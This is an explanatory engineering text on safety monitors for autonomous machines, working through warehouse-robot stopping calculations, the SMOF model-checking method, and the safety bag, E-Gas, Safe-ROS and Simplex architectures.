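Pulling over is a good reaction to a minor collision with another car because it clears the lane, but the car should do it only if nobody is underneath or caught against it. During normal driving, a clear view ahead is reasonable evidence that the path is free, but a person who disappears from the sensors at the moment of impact may well be under the car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* recounts that the woman the robotaxi hit had dropped out of view of its lidar object detection.

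The manoeuvre also relied on the perception that had just failed. A simple interlock would have needed much less perception. After contact with anything that might be a person, it would keep the wheels locked until a human confirmed that the car could move. It would sometimes block a lane after a harmless bump and would not free a trapped person, but it would keep the car from dragging them before help arrived.

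Cruise's recall of 950 vehicles changed how they behave after collisions. The company told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that its cars might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after some crashes, including those with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

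## Matching observations and reactions to hazards

A monitor covers a hazard only if it can distinguish the hazard from safe situations early enough and has a reaction that works in that situation within the time left. A bumper with a contact switch very reliably distinguishes a collision from free driving, but only once the robot has touched someone. A drone's monitor may detect a failing battery minutes ahead, but this doesn't help if the drone has nowhere to land.

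An observed quantity usually has to change gradually to give the monitor time to react. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems* (Mekki-Mokhtar, Blanquart and colleagues, 2012) sets out the conditions under which a safety margin exists. A speed reading can have a margin below the limit, but a sensor that reports only whether a robot's arm is folded or extended can't, because no reading lies between the two. The monitor then needs a margin on another quantity, such as the robot's speed.

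### Seven causes of harm on the warehouse robot

Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor has its own laser scanner, speed sensor and watchdog. It receives the controller's routes and commands, can change or refuse them, and can brake without the controller. It also has its own map of zones and finds its position from markers in the floor. For each cause of harm, the table gives the sufficient observation level closest to the hardware and the mildest sufficient reaction.

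| Cause | Lowest observation level | Lowest reaction level | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller commands 3 m/s, above the limit of 2 m/s | Plans and commands | Correct the command | Yes |
| The laser scanner freezes and keeps sending its last scan | Sensor data | Correct the command to zero speed | Yes, with a larger margin |
| The planned route enters a forbidden zone | Plans and commands | Refuse the route | Yes, if the monitor's map is right |
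| The controller's computer hangs | Hardware and timing | Brake directly | Yes |
| A rack hides a person | Surroundings | None in time at 2 m/s | **No** |
| The brakes fail | The machine's state | None | **No** |
| The laser can't detect a glass door | None | None | **No** |

Each entry applies to only one cause of a hazard. Correcting the command is enough when the controller commands 3 m/s, but the robot can also exceed its speed limit on a ramp while the command is correct, so the monitor has to measure the speed and brake in that case.

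Detection time adds to the required margin, for example when the scanner freezes. Readings from a working scanner normally vary slightly even in front of a bare wall, so a run of identical scans indicates a freeze. If the monitor waits 0.2 s to be sure, the margin for an approaching person has to grow from 3.78 m to 4.50 m. If the scanner stops sending data, a watchdog is enough to detect the fault.

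The monitor can detect failed brakes from the robot's deceleration, but only once the robot needs to brake. One remedy is to test the brakes at walking pace before each shift and keep the robot from starting if they are weak. Only a second, independent means of stopping would cover brake failures during the shift. Detecting the glass door requires a different sensor, such as ultrasound with a range of at least 1.7 m. The designer could also mark the door as a forbidden zone, but this works only for doors on the map.

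### The person behind the rack

A worker is standing still behind the end of a rack, and the scanner first detects them at 1.2 m. The robot needs 1.7 m to stop from 2 m/s, including the allowance for sensor error. Even if the monitor triggers the brakes immediately, the robot travels 0.6 m before they act and hits the worker at about 1.3 m/s.

A stronger reaction isn't available, because the monitor is already braking as hard as it can. A faster one would have to cut the reaction time from 0.3 s to 0.05 s. The remaining option is to react before the worker is visible. If the monitor caps the speed at 1.5 m/s near racks, the stopping distance becomes:

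0.3 × 1.5 + 1.5²/(2 × 2) + 0.1 = 0.45 + 0.56 + 0.10 = 1.11 m

This leaves 9 cm to spare. The monitor now uses its map to observe a place where someone could be hidden, and the speed cap replaces an emergency stop that would come too late. The robot must have slowed to the capped speed by the point where its view shortens to 1.2 m. Slowing from 2 to 1.5 m/s takes 1.04 m, including the reaction time, so the zone has to start at least that far before this point, plus any error in the robot's position.

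The calculation covers only a worker who stands still. If the worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs 2.79 m. To stop within 1.2 m, it would have to drive at about 0.5 m/s. A 30 m aisle takes 15 s at 2 m/s, 20 s at 1.5 m/s and 60 s at 0.5 m/s. The designer may prefer a barrier that keeps people from stepping out at the rack ends, or a fixed sensor that can see around them. Without one of these, the row is only partly covered at 1.5 m/s.

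Each further reduction in speed would make the robot safer, but eventually the robot would do no useful work. A method for designing rules therefore has to check that the rules are permissive enough for the robot to do its job, as well as safe.

### How SMOF finds rules

The Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF), a method and set of tools from the Toulouse laboratory LAAS-CNRS, derives a monitor's rules from a model. Before SMOF, engineers typically wrote these rules ad hoc, according to the laboratory's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*. SMOF can also use temporary interventions, which the monitor can switch on and off as the situation changes.

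The Kuka robot's invariant against driving fast with its arm extended is a good example because its model is small. The robot needs this invariant because it avoids collisions using only the distance from its platform to obstacles, so an extended arm could hit someone (Machin, Dufossé and colleagues, 2014, *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking*).

The engineer first models what the monitor can observe. The speed is either low, within the margin below the limit, or high (at or above the limit), and the arm is either folded or extended. Of the six resulting states, only high speed with the arm extended is catastrophic. The model includes every change between states unless the engineer rules it out as physically impossible. For example, the speed can't jump from low to high without passing through the margin. Because the model contains no assumptions about the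 controller's behaviour, the resulting rules don't depend on the controller being correct.

Next, the engineer enters each intervention's effect and preconditions. For example, braking prevents the speed from rising into the next class, and blocking the arm prevents a folded arm from unfolding. In the model, an intervention can only remove possible changes of state.

The software then identifies the warning states; the Kuka model has three. A strategy assigns zero or more interventions to each warning state. Two interventions give four choices per state, so there are 4³ = 64 possible strategies. The search builds strategies one warning state at a time and drops a partial strategy as soon as it meets a rejection criterion. It tests strategies with NuSMV, a model checker, which is a program that determines whether a property holds for all possible behaviour of a model.

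### Safety and permissiveness as formulas

SMOF states its conditions in computation tree logic, a temporal logic for systems whose future can branch. A means "on every path" and E "on at least one path". G means "at every step" and F "at some step". The safety condition is:

AG ¬cata

On every path, at every step, the robot is not in a catastrophic state. A monitor that never releases the brakes satisfies this condition, so SMOF also requires the following for every state s that is not catastrophic:

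AG EF s

Wherever the robot has got to, some path must still lead to s. This is universal permissiveness, and it fails if the brakes are always on, because the robot can never reach a state in which it moves. Simple permissiveness is weaker:

EF s

This requires only a path from the initial state to s, so it allows interventions that the robot can't undo by itself. The rule that keeps Sterela's runway robot out of prohibited zones needs this weaker requirement. SMOF found no universally permissive strategy for that rule because the robot can't drive away after a full stop near a zone.

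Machin and colleagues add a stricter condition, AG EF (s ∧ EG s), which also requires that the robot be able to remain in s. This matters for tasks that take time. If the monitor brakes whenever the arm is extended and the speed is within the margin, the robot can pass through that state but can't work in it. They use this condition mainly to compare strategies, since ensuring safety usually means giving up some of this permissiveness.

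### The Kuka cases

With braking as the only intervention, the search finds a safe strategy for the extended arm, but the strategy is too restrictive. The monitor has to brake whenever the speed enters the margin, even if the arm is folded, because the arm might extend just as the speed crosses the limit. The robot can therefore never drive fast with its arm folded, even though doing so is safe.

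Blocking the arm solves this. The table shows the strategy that SMOF finds with both interventions.

| | Low speed | Speed within the margin | Speed at or above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm folded | Safe, no intervention | Warning: block the arm | Warning: block the arm |
| Arm extended | Safe, no intervention | Warning: brake | Catastrophic, unreachable |

The robot can now reach all five non-catastrophic states, but engineers have to make a second intervention reliable. Masson notes that this can mean adding actuators, improving existing ones or writing new safety software.

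In another case, braking wasn't even enough for safety. The robot carries open-topped boxes and must not tilt a gripped box beyond a certain angle. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating, but it couldn't keep the robot from gripping a box when the gripper was already tilted. One solution was to weaken the invariant so that it applied only outside the storage area. The industrial partner considered falling parts less dangerous inside that area because they would fall from a low height. The other solution kept the original invariant and let the monitor lock the gripper open while the arm was tilted.

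The third case involves boxes on the platform, which could slide off at high speed, so the robot has a lower speed limit when it carries one. The monitor can brake but can't control whether a box is there, so the only safe strategy was to keep to the lower limit all the time. Machin and colleagues then added an assumption that only the robot's own arm places boxes on the platform. With the gripper included in the model, the software found 32 satisfactory strategies. None of them covers a worker who breaks the rules and puts a box on the platform by hand. The assumption made the robot useful again by excluding this source of the hazard, and an assessor should record it as a gap in coverage.

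### When no satisfactory strategy exists

If the search fails, the original tool reports only that there is no solution. The engineer can search again without the permissiveness condition, which shows whether safety is achievable but not what the robot would lose. Masson's thesis adds three kinds of help.

The diagnosis lists the states that a safe but restrictive strategy makes unreachable and identifies which intervention, in which warning state, blocks access to them. For the Kuka robot with braking alone, it shows that braking within the margin prevents the robot from reaching high speed with the arm folded. The engineer can decide whether that loss matters. For Sterela's robot with braking alone, it shows that the robot can never move with a lamp under its arm, which is clearly unacceptable.

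The engineer can also relax permissiveness to fit the robot's tasks by naming the functions the robot needs and the states that provide them. For the Kuka robot, the functions are driving at cruising speed, driving slowly or stopping, folding the arm and extending it. The condition becomes AG EF f for each function f, which requires that at least one state providing f remain reachable, rather than every harmless state.

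Under this condition, the strategy that uses only the brakes is acceptable, because cruising speed lies below the margin. It also has an advantage over the strategy with two interventions, because the monitor never interferes with the arm. Whether a rule is too restrictive therefore depends on what the robot has to do. A designer who later wants the robot to drive faster will have to reconsider the strategy.

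If even these requirements rule out every strategy, the engineer can reduce a function (for example, from cruising to driving slowly), require it only until the monitor first intervenes, or give it up. For Sterela's prohibited zones, Masson accepts that the robot can't move again after a full stop. She argues that a controller that has driven the robot so close to a zone is probably faulty.

The remaining aid suggests new interventions, starting from an imaginary one that prevents only the step into the catastrophic state. For the Kuka arm, this intervention would control the speed and the arm together so precisely that either could change but the two could never reach the dangerous combination. Masson considers such joint control too complex to rely on, so the method splits it into simpler interventions that each affect one variable. The engineer then removes any that are impossible to build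 and adds preconditions to those that take time to work.

Masson tested the idea on the examples by hand, as she had not yet implemented it in software. For the extended arm, the method produced the arm block that engineers had already found. For the tilted box, she began with no interventions, and the method suggested four. After she added realistic preconditions, the search returned two strategies. One was the known solution, which stops the arm's rotation when the arm holds a box and locks the gripper when the arm is tilted. The other opened the gripper and dropped the box before the arm tilted too far.

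### Rules that conflict

Dropping the box satisfies the invariant about tilting, because the robot no longer holds a box, but it violates another invariant, that the robot must not drop a box. SMOF can miss this at first because it models each invariant separately, which keeps the models small enough for engineers to check.

Masson describes a similar conflict between two rules for a car. One makes the car brake when it gets too close to the vehicle ahead, and the other makes it accelerate when the vehicle behind gets too close. Each is reasonable, but in dense traffic both can apply at once.

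To find conflicts, the engineer merges the separate models and their strategies into one. A variable that appears in several models needs a common set of classes. For example, Sterela's speed rule divides speed into three classes, while its collision rule uses only two, stopped and moving. The merged model has four classes: stopped, moving normally, within the margin and too fast. When one rule triggers an intervention, the effect of that intervention applies throughout the merged model.

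Some conflicts show up immediately. If one rule requires the speed to rise and another requires it to fall, NuSMV can't compute a next state. Others involve effects that the model doesn't represent, such as two actuators straining against each other. Machin and colleagues propose listing all interventions that can occur together so that an expert can review them. In Masson's version, the engineer specifies which pairs i and j are incompatible, and NuSMV checks that they never coincide:

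AG ¬(i ∧ j)

It also has to recheck permissiveness, because one rule's intervention can block states that another rule left reachable. Sterela's four strategies passed these checks.

The rules in the warehouse robot's table mostly avoid this problem because their reactions only slow or stop the robot. If two rules set different speed limits, the monitor can enforce the lower one. But suppose the designer adds a rule that the robot must not stand in a fire door. If a worker steps in front of the robot in the doorway, one rule requires it to stop and the other to move. A better rule would keep the robot out of the doorway until there is free space beyond it. This makes the conflict rarer, but a worker could still step into that space, so stopping for people needs priority.

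### Limits of the method

One step in the model can represent a millisecond or a minute, so NuSMV can't determine whether a reaction finishes in time. For the person behind the rack, an engineer might model distance as far, near and touching, with no jumps between classes. NuSMV would then confirm that it is safe to brake when someone is near. The actual robot would still hit the worker, because 1.2 m is less than 1.7 m. The engineer has to calculate the margin separately and check that people can't appear inside it.

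The model can also be wrong because the engineer leaves out a link between two variables, such as the fact that a stationary robot can't get closer to a fixed zone. The model then allows more changes than are physically possible. A strategy that is safe in this larger model is also safe in the accurate one, but the result on permissiveness is no longer reliable. Machin and colleagues also limit the method to invariants that compare variables with fixed thresholds.

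Model size is another problem. The detailed collision model for Sterela's robot has 94 warning states and two interventions, so there are 4⁹⁴ possible strategies, or about 4 × 10⁵⁶. The more thorough search could not finish in a realistic time. A faster search, which can miss valid strategies, finished in four minutes and found none. Masson then wrote a strategy by hand, based on a simpler model, and NuSMV confirmed that it was safe and universally permissive. For large models, the tool may therefore be more useful for checking strategies than for finding them.

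LAAS-CNRS lists three industrial robots to which it has applied SMOF, one each from Kuka, Sterela and Kuhn, whose robot feeds livestock. This is reasonable evidence that the method works on real design problems, but the laboratory that developed it also carried out the studies, so they don't show how much other engineers would gain from it.

The most important assumption is that the whole safety channel is free of faults. Machin and colleagues treat the monitor's sensors as perfect and its interventions as always effective when their preconditions hold. They rely on redundancy and conventional verification to make this true. In the warehouse robot's table, the frozen scanner, the failed brakes and the undetected glass door all violate the assumption, so a proof that the rules are safe would cover none of them. An engineer can bring the frozen scanner into the model by adding a variable for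 whether its readings are changing and a rule that stops the robot when they are not. This wouldn't help with the glass door, because the scanner is working normally and its readings look like those from an open doorway.

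## Architectures that block or stop the controller

A monitor prevents harm only if its decisions reach the motors even when the controller is faulty. The simplest architectures that ensure this only block or stop the controller. They suit machines that are safe when stopped or when a command is withheld, such as the warehouse robot, a car engine or a railway signal.

Safety engineers distinguish three acceptable ways for a function to fail. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (Dantas and Nigam, 2021) defines them for cars. A fail-silent function shuts down so that its wrong results don't spread. A fail-safe function also switches to a safe state. A fail-operational function keeps working just as safely after a set number of faults, as a lane-keeping system typically must. Blocking or stopping the controller can make a machine fail-silent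 or fail-safe, but making it fail-operational requires a backup.

### The single channel

In a single-channel architecture, sensor data enters the controller and its commands go straight to the motors. No other component observes the controller or can override it. The controller must therefore meet all the safety requirements on its task, both for failure rates and for the rigour of development, as Fenn and colleagues explain. If a single neural network steers from camera images, that network must meet all of these requirements.

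Fenn and colleagues think a single channel may be acceptable when the safety requirements are minimal, perhaps because the system has limited use, but probably not when they are moderate or higher. A floor-cleaning robot that is too light and slow to injure anyone could reasonably use a single channel. A designer can sometimes lower the safety requirements mechanically. For example, a robot whose motor is too weak to exceed a safe speed doesn't need a monitor to enforce that speed.

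### An active controller with a monitor

The monitor-actuator pattern, which aviation engineers call active-monitor parallel design, adds a monitor and a way to cut off the controller. *Less Manual Work for Safety Engineers* (Dantas, Kondeva and Nigam, 2020) describes a version in which the monitor receives copies of the controller's inputs and outputs and sends a fail-safe signal if they are inconsistent. For example, if the warehouse robot's controller commands 1.5 m/s with a pallet one metre ahead, the monitor rejects the command and applies the brakes.

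Dantas and colleagues send the fail-safe signal to the monitored function, which must still be able to respond. If the monitor instead opens a switch between the controller and the motors, stopping doesn't depend on the controller's response. The switch must also engage the brakes, or the robot may coast.

This pattern covers wrong outputs. Dantas and colleagues use a watchdog for loss of function, such as a frozen controller. They also wrote software that lists the hazards a design does not control. It treats a hazard as uncontrolled unless a rule shows otherwise, and a hazard with several causes as controlled only if every cause is controlled. In their example, a car's adaptive cruise control can accelerate wrongly because of a fault in the distance sensor, the speed sensor or the calculation. A monitor that checks the calculation against the same wrong distance will accept the result,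 so the designer has to cover the sensor separately.

With this pattern, the machine stops working once the monitor cuts off its controller. The warehouse robot, for example, then blocks the aisle until someone restarts it, even if the alarm was false. The pattern therefore makes sense when the machine can stop almost anywhere, occasional stops are tolerable and a simple calculation can identify dangerous outputs.

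In aviation, the usual allocation for the most critical functions is DAL A for the monitor and DAL C for the controller. Fenn and colleagues list further conditions for this reduction when they discuss runtime assurance, which adds a backup to the monitor:

- Developers can take credit for the reduction only once. If they have already used it at the level of the whole system, they can't use it again for a component.
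- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the controller under all operating conditions.
- No failure of the controller may cause the monitor to fail.

Isolating the two components can in principle satisfy the last condition, but Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear whether a learned controller can meet the other two. Complete detection looks especially hard, because the three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested caught only about half of the network's errors between them.

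Conventional software can also be difficult to monitor. In an EASA project on monitors for flight control laws, which turn a pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, the main challenges included making the monitors independent enough and setting their thresholds.

### The safety bag

A safety bag checks every command against a set of rules and releases only those it approves, so a crash of the safety bag blocks all commands. This is the main difference from the active-monitor pattern, in which the monitor usually lets commands through until it detects a problem, and the controller may therefore continue unchecked if the monitor crashes.

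Blocking the controller suits railways, where a signal can stay red. An early example is the Austrian interlocking Elektra, whose prototype safety module held its rules as if-then statements. Alcatel Austria began developing Elektra in 1985 (Kantz and Koza, 1995, *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*). For safety, it had two channels with different designs, so that one design error was less likely to affect both. The company used triplication to make the system reliable and available, so that the railway would not stop at every computer fault.

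When the main computer sends a command to turn a signal green, a safety bag could block it if any points on the route are unlocked, a train occupies part of the route, or the route crosses one already approved. To check for crossings, the safety bag needs its own record of approved routes, because two routes can each be safe alone but conflict with each other. It would still approve a command that sends a train to the wrong platform along a clear route, because that error doesn't risk a collision.

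A safety bag protects against wrong commands, whatever their cause, if its rules address them and its information is correct. It can't compensate for a track sensor that reports an occupied section as clear, or for points that don't move as commanded. It also doesn't protect against hazards that arise without a new command, such as a person stepping in front of a robot that is carrying out an approved command.

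A moving robot also needs a way to stop when no approved command arrives. The motor drive could brake after 100 ms without one, and the warehouse robot would travel 20 cm in that time. The safety bag is better suited to separate requests, such as "open the gripper" or "enter zone 4", where refusal leaves the machine in a safe state. R2C, a request checker for robots, applies the same principle.

### E-Gas

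In a car with an electronic throttle, no mechanical link connects the accelerator pedal to the engine, so a computing fault could accelerate the car against the driver's wishes. To address this problem, a working group of the German car industry association VDA standardised a monitoring concept called E-Gas, after the German for an electronic accelerator. The concept has three levels, and the first two usually run on the same processor.

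Level 1 controls the engine. It reads the pedal and sets the throttle, fuel and ignition.

Level 2 checks the resulting torque with a separate calculation. In the Bosch patent *Method and device for controlling a vehicle drive unit*, level 2 derives a permissible torque from the pedal position and engine speed, and estimates the actual torque from the engine load, speed and ignition angle. A fault counter goes up each time the estimate exceeds the permissible torque and goes down otherwise. When the counter reaches its maximum, level 2 reports a fault.

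Level 3 checks that the processor and level 2 are working. It includes a separate circuit that sends the processor randomly chosen questions. An earlier Bosch patent by Bederna and Zeller, *Method and arrangement for controlling the drive unit of a vehicle*, explains how the processor forms an answer. Each question selects some of the monitoring programs. One counter advances when the processor enters a selected program, and another advances by a different amount when it leaves. The two totals are the answer, so it will be wrong if the processor skips a program or gets stuck in one. A background process can hide a freeze from a simple watchdog, but not from this check, because the processor has to run the monitoring programs to answer correctly.

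The table traces three faults through the levels.

| Fault | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong calculation opens the throttle too far | Sends the wrong command | Detects excessive torque and limits the air supply | Confirms that level 2 is running |
| A memory error raises level 2's torque limit | Works normally | Would accept excessive torque | Detects the error with a memory test or test data and shuts off the engine's output circuits |
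| The processor freezes | Stops calculating; the throttle may stay open | Stops too | Receives no valid answer, resets the processor and can shut off the output circuits |

The first fault normally takes about half a second to confirm. *Safety concept in electronic throttle control of internal combustion engine controllers* (Gruenter, 2011), a Porsche patent, describes trials in which confirmation could take more than a minute when traction control intervened. Traction control briefly reduces the torque, and each reduction probably reset the fault counter.

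The remedy is to lower the counter by a fixed amount instead of resetting it. Suppose level 2 checks the torque every 10 ms and reports a fault when the counter reaches 50. If traction control brings the torque below the limit at every fifth check, a counter that resets never gets past 4. If the counter drops by 1 instead, it gains 3 in every five checks and reaches 50 after about 0.8 s. Gruenter reports similar delays of 0.7 to 0.8 s with the new method.

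The memory error is harder to notice because the car drives normally until level 1 also fails. One memory test stores each value twice, the second time with all its bits inverted, so if a bit flips, the copies are no longer exact inverses. The question-and-answer check helps less here because it shows that the monitoring programs ran but not that they calculated correctly.

The later Bosch patent therefore adds a test with artificial data. The separate circuit triggers it, for example every 200 ms while the driver's foot is off the pedal. Level 2 then replaces some measurements with values that imply a high torque, and its fault counter must rise to the maximum. If cruise control is on, level 2 allows more torque, so the test may not set off the alarm. In that case, the circuit keeps the test running, and level 2 repeats the calculation as if cruise control were off. If there is still no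 alarm, the circuit shuts off the engine's output circuits or restricts its power.

According to the engineer nvdungx, in *EGAS Architecture Concept*, the E-Gas guidelines call for staged reactions and permit an engine stop only when no other controllable reaction is possible. They also require a test of the shut-off paths in every driving cycle. In a related patent, *Method and device for monitoring and controlling a vehicle engine*, the first stage is a "limp mode" that keeps all the engine's functions but limits its speed.

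E-Gas depends on level 2 estimating the permissible torque well, which gets harder as engines become more complex. Bederna (2005), in *Method and device for monitoring a computing element in a motor vehicle*, warns that the quality of monitoring declines as level 1 gains functions. Level 2 has only a few input signals, and it needs wider tolerances when level 1 adjusts itself, for instance by relearning the pedal's end positions. Bederna proposes testing the safety-relevant programs in level 1 directly with known data, so that developers can omit level 2. These tests detect only hardware faults, so software errors have to be found during development. The method would suit a robot with a learned controller poorly, because such a controller can make dangerous mistakes even when the hardware works.

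Texas Instruments, which makes chips for such systems, suggests using E-Gas beyond engine control where it fits the new application's timing, environment and means of diagnosis. In the warehouse robot, level 1 would plan and set the speed, and level 2 would compare the actual speed with the maximum the scanner reading allows. Level 3 would need its own connection to the brakes. However, if the robot waited half a second to confirm a fault, it would need to add 1.8 m to its margin for an approaching person.

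*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) applies the question-and-answer principle to a network of computers. One monitor sends questions to the other computers. A second monitor, developed to a high integrity level, checks the first and can cut its power.

### Safe-ROS

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) developed a monitor for robots that use ROS, a software framework for connecting a robot's programs. They tested it on an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled robot intended to inspect a nuclear waste store. The safety function's only requirement was that the robot must stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

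The robot's ordinary navigation software plans a path and sends speed commands towards the wheels. A separate program finds the shortest distance in the laser scan. If that distance is less than 5 cm, the program sends the fact "too close" to a small software agent, whose only plan is to request a stop. An interceptor between the navigation software and the wheels then replaces every speed command with zero.

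The researchers verified two parts of this design. They first translated the requirement into temporal logic:

G (too_close → F stopped)

Whenever the agent registers "too close", it must eventually register "stopped". A model checker confirmed this property for all the agent's possible behaviour. The researchers also modelled the interceptor in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. They proved that it outputs zero speed when a stop is requested and otherwise passes commands on unchanged.

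The first result sets no deadline for "eventually", because the model checker doesn't support explicit timing. The proof also doesn't establish that the wheels have stopped, because the agent's plan itself records "stopped" immediately after sending the request. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover errors in perception, delayed messages or uncertain actuators.

In simulation, the robot visited three inspection points and returned to its start. The safety function stopped it frequently, and still stopped it several times after the researchers adjusted the navigation software to avoid unsafe areas. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. The paper does not report the number of trials or how close the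 robot came to the obstacles.

Five centimetres is also little room to stop. Even with a perfect sensor, a robot with the warehouse robot's brakes and reaction time could stop within 5 cm only if it were moving at about 0.15 m/s or less.

The prototype separates the controller from the safety function less than the architecture intends. Both run on the same computer and use the same laser scanner, so a crash or a bad reading can affect both. The interceptor forwards commands unless a stop request arrives, so if the agent crashes, the robot keeps driving without protection. A safer version would require a regular "clear" signal and stop the robot when the signal ceased, as a safety bag would.

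Benjumea and colleagues note that a hardware cut-off could do the same job as their current safety function. They chose a programmable agent so that it could later handle more complicated reactions, such as driving back to a door. Such reactions would be useful in a nuclear store, where the robot might otherwise stop in a hazardous place. Safe-ROS demonstrates well how to trace a requirement through to a working robot, but there is little evidence yet of how many faults it would cover.

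### When a range check is not enough

Many of these designs are easiest to assure when the monitor only compares an output with fixed limits. However, a learned controller can produce an output that is within the limits but unsafe at that moment. Developers can also build a network whose output never leaves the permitted range, so a range check never raises an alarm. The check is sufficient only if every value in the range is safe in every situation the machine may enter.

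One solution is to calculate the limit from the situation, as E-Gas does with torque. The warehouse robot's monitor can measure the distance d to a stationary obstacle and calculate the highest speed from which the robot can still stop:

v = a(√(t² + 2(d − e)/a) − t)

With the robot's usual values, the speed limit is 2 m/s when an obstacle is 1.7 m away, 1.4 m/s at 1 m and 0.8 m/s at 0.5 m. The monitor can apply this limit without information about how the network chose the command, but the limit depends on how the obstacle might move. If the obstacle could be a person walking towards the robot, the limit at 1.7 m falls to 0.85 m/s.

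For a car, the monitor may need to check the whole planned path. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) mentions a monitor that assesses whether a planned trajectory is safe, and another that checks perception using a dynamic occupancy grid. The grid divides the surroundings into cells and estimates which are occupied and how their contents are moving. A monitor with this grid can reject a path through an occupied cell without recognising whether a pedestrian or a bin is there, or predicting which inputs will cause the network to make a mistake.

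These checks also complicate the monitor, and Fenn and colleagues warn that its decision logic can become as hard to assure as the controller. It may be better to restrict the machine before that happens. If a fence keeps people out and the robot moves too slowly for any collision to cause serious damage, the monitor may only need to check that the robot stays below a fixed speed limit.

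## Architectures that hand over to a backup or correct commands

A drone in flight or a car in a motorway lane can't safely just stop, so it needs a way to keep flying or driving after the monitor rejects the controller. The system can either hand control to a simpler backup or correct the controller's commands and leave it in charge.

The simplest version has a controller and a backup but no monitor. The controller must detect its own failure, suspend itself and alert the backup. Fenn and colleagues expect this to work better when the controller produces no output than when it produces a wrong one, because a missing output is easier to detect. They found little evidence that learned components can diagnose their own errors. A network that misses a pedestrian usually gives no sign of it, so a separate monitor has to trigger the switch to the backup.

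### Simplex

Simplex is the standard design of this kind. Lui Sha described it in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has three parts:

- a main controller, which performs well but which engineers can't fully verify
- a backup controller, which performs less well but which they can verify
- a monitor with a switch, which determines whose commands reach the motors

The main controller normally operates the machine. The monitor switches to the backup if the machine is about to leave the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the backup can still keep it safe. This region is usually smaller than the set of safe states. For example, a car one metre from a wall at 100 km/h hasn't crashed yet, but no backup could stop it in time.

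The safety argument has two steps, neither of which depends on the main controller. First, the machine stays safe if the backup takes over anywhere in the recoverable region. Second, the backup takes over in time if the monitor always switches before the machine leaves that region.

Engineers determine the region before the machine goes into service, so they have to know in advance what situations the machine can meet. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* calls this a "closed world assumption". The assumption is reasonable for a machine in a fenced hall but doubtful on a public road. The paper, from the Swedish university KTH, relaxes it in its design for cars.

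### A braking example

Suppose the warehouse robot works in a corridor that is also a fire exit, so it must not stay stopped there. Its backup controller brakes for obstacles and otherwise follows a painted line at walking pace to a parking bay.

A pallet stands at distance d in front of the robot. With the usual deceleration a of 2 m/s² and sensor error e of 0.1 m, the backup can stop in time if its brakes are already working and

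d ≥ v²/2a + e

This is the recoverable region for a stationary obstacle. The monitor has to switch earlier than this, because a faulty controller could accelerate the robot at A = 1 m/s² during the reaction time t of 0.3 s. It must therefore switch when the distance falls to

vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/2a + e

| Robot's speed | Edge of the recoverable region | Distance at which the monitor must switch |
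|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.35 m | 0.87 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.66 m | 1.41 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.10 m | 2.07 m |

The last value exceeds the earlier margin of 1.70 m because that calculation assumed a constant speed until the brakes acted.

At 2 m/s and 1.5 m from the pallet, the robot is still in the recoverable region, but it will hit the pallet if the monitor waits until this point to switch to the backup. The robot travels at least 0.6 m before the brakes act, which leaves at most 0.9 m, and it needs 1 m to stop.

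The switching distance also depends on how hard the backup can brake. If the backup used a separate brake that managed only 1 m/s², the monitor would have to switch at 3.39 m instead of 2.07 m. A weak backup therefore restricts the machine more, even when the main controller is working perfectly.

This is a problem when the main controller is meant to handle conditions that simpler software can't. Suppose a learned controller can fly a drone in winds of 15 m/s and the backup can manage only 10 m/s. The designer must either keep the drone on the ground in winds above 10 m/s, which gives up much of the benefit of the learned controller, or fly it in those winds without a working backup. The main controller is also most likely to fail in difficult conditions. Fenn and colleagues advise designers to consider how often the backup will have to operate, and whether a basic "limp home" ability is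 enough.

### Returning control

Staying with the backup is the easiest choice to justify, but it often ends the task. If the main controller failed only because of sun glare on its camera, the robot could reasonably resume work a minute later.

Returning control as soon as the robot is back within the switching threshold can cause repeated switching. In the example, the backup starts braking at 2 m/s, and the robot is back within the threshold once it has slowed to about 0.7 m/s, roughly 0.6 m from the pallet. If the main controller still doesn't detect the pallet, it accelerates and the backup has to take over again almost at once, so the robot creeps towards the pallet in jerks. On an aircraft, switching between controllers can make the motion unstable even if each controller would be stable alone.

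A designer can prevent repeated switching between the main controller and the backup by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking over. For example, the main controller might regain control only after the robot has kept half a metre more than the required distance for five seconds and the main controller's proposed commands have passed the monitor's checks throughout that time. After three takeovers in ten minutes, the backup could keep control until someone inspects the robot. The backup also has to start from the robot's actual speed and steering angle, or the handover will cause a jolt.

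### Simulating the proposed command

The switching distances above allow for the worst thing the main controller could do. Later versions of Simplex instead check the command the controller proposes. In each cycle, the monitor simulates the machine carrying out this command until the backup could take effect, and then simulates the machine under the backup's control. The monitor releases the command if the whole simulated path is safe and otherwise lets the backup take over.

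Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and the pallet is 1.3 m away. A command to accelerate at 1 m/s² would require 1.41 m, so the monitor rejects it. A command to hold the speed requires only 0.45 + 0.56 + 0.10 = 1.11 m, so the monitor accepts it. The original version would already have switched to the backup at 1.41 m.

With this method, engineers also don't have to calculate the whole recoverable region in advance, which is difficult for a machine with many moving parts. When the monitor accepts a command, it has already found a safe way for the backup to take over afterwards, so it has a plan ready if it rejects the next command. The guarantee depends on the simulation, which has to finish within one control cycle and include the worst likely delay, braking and movement of other objects.

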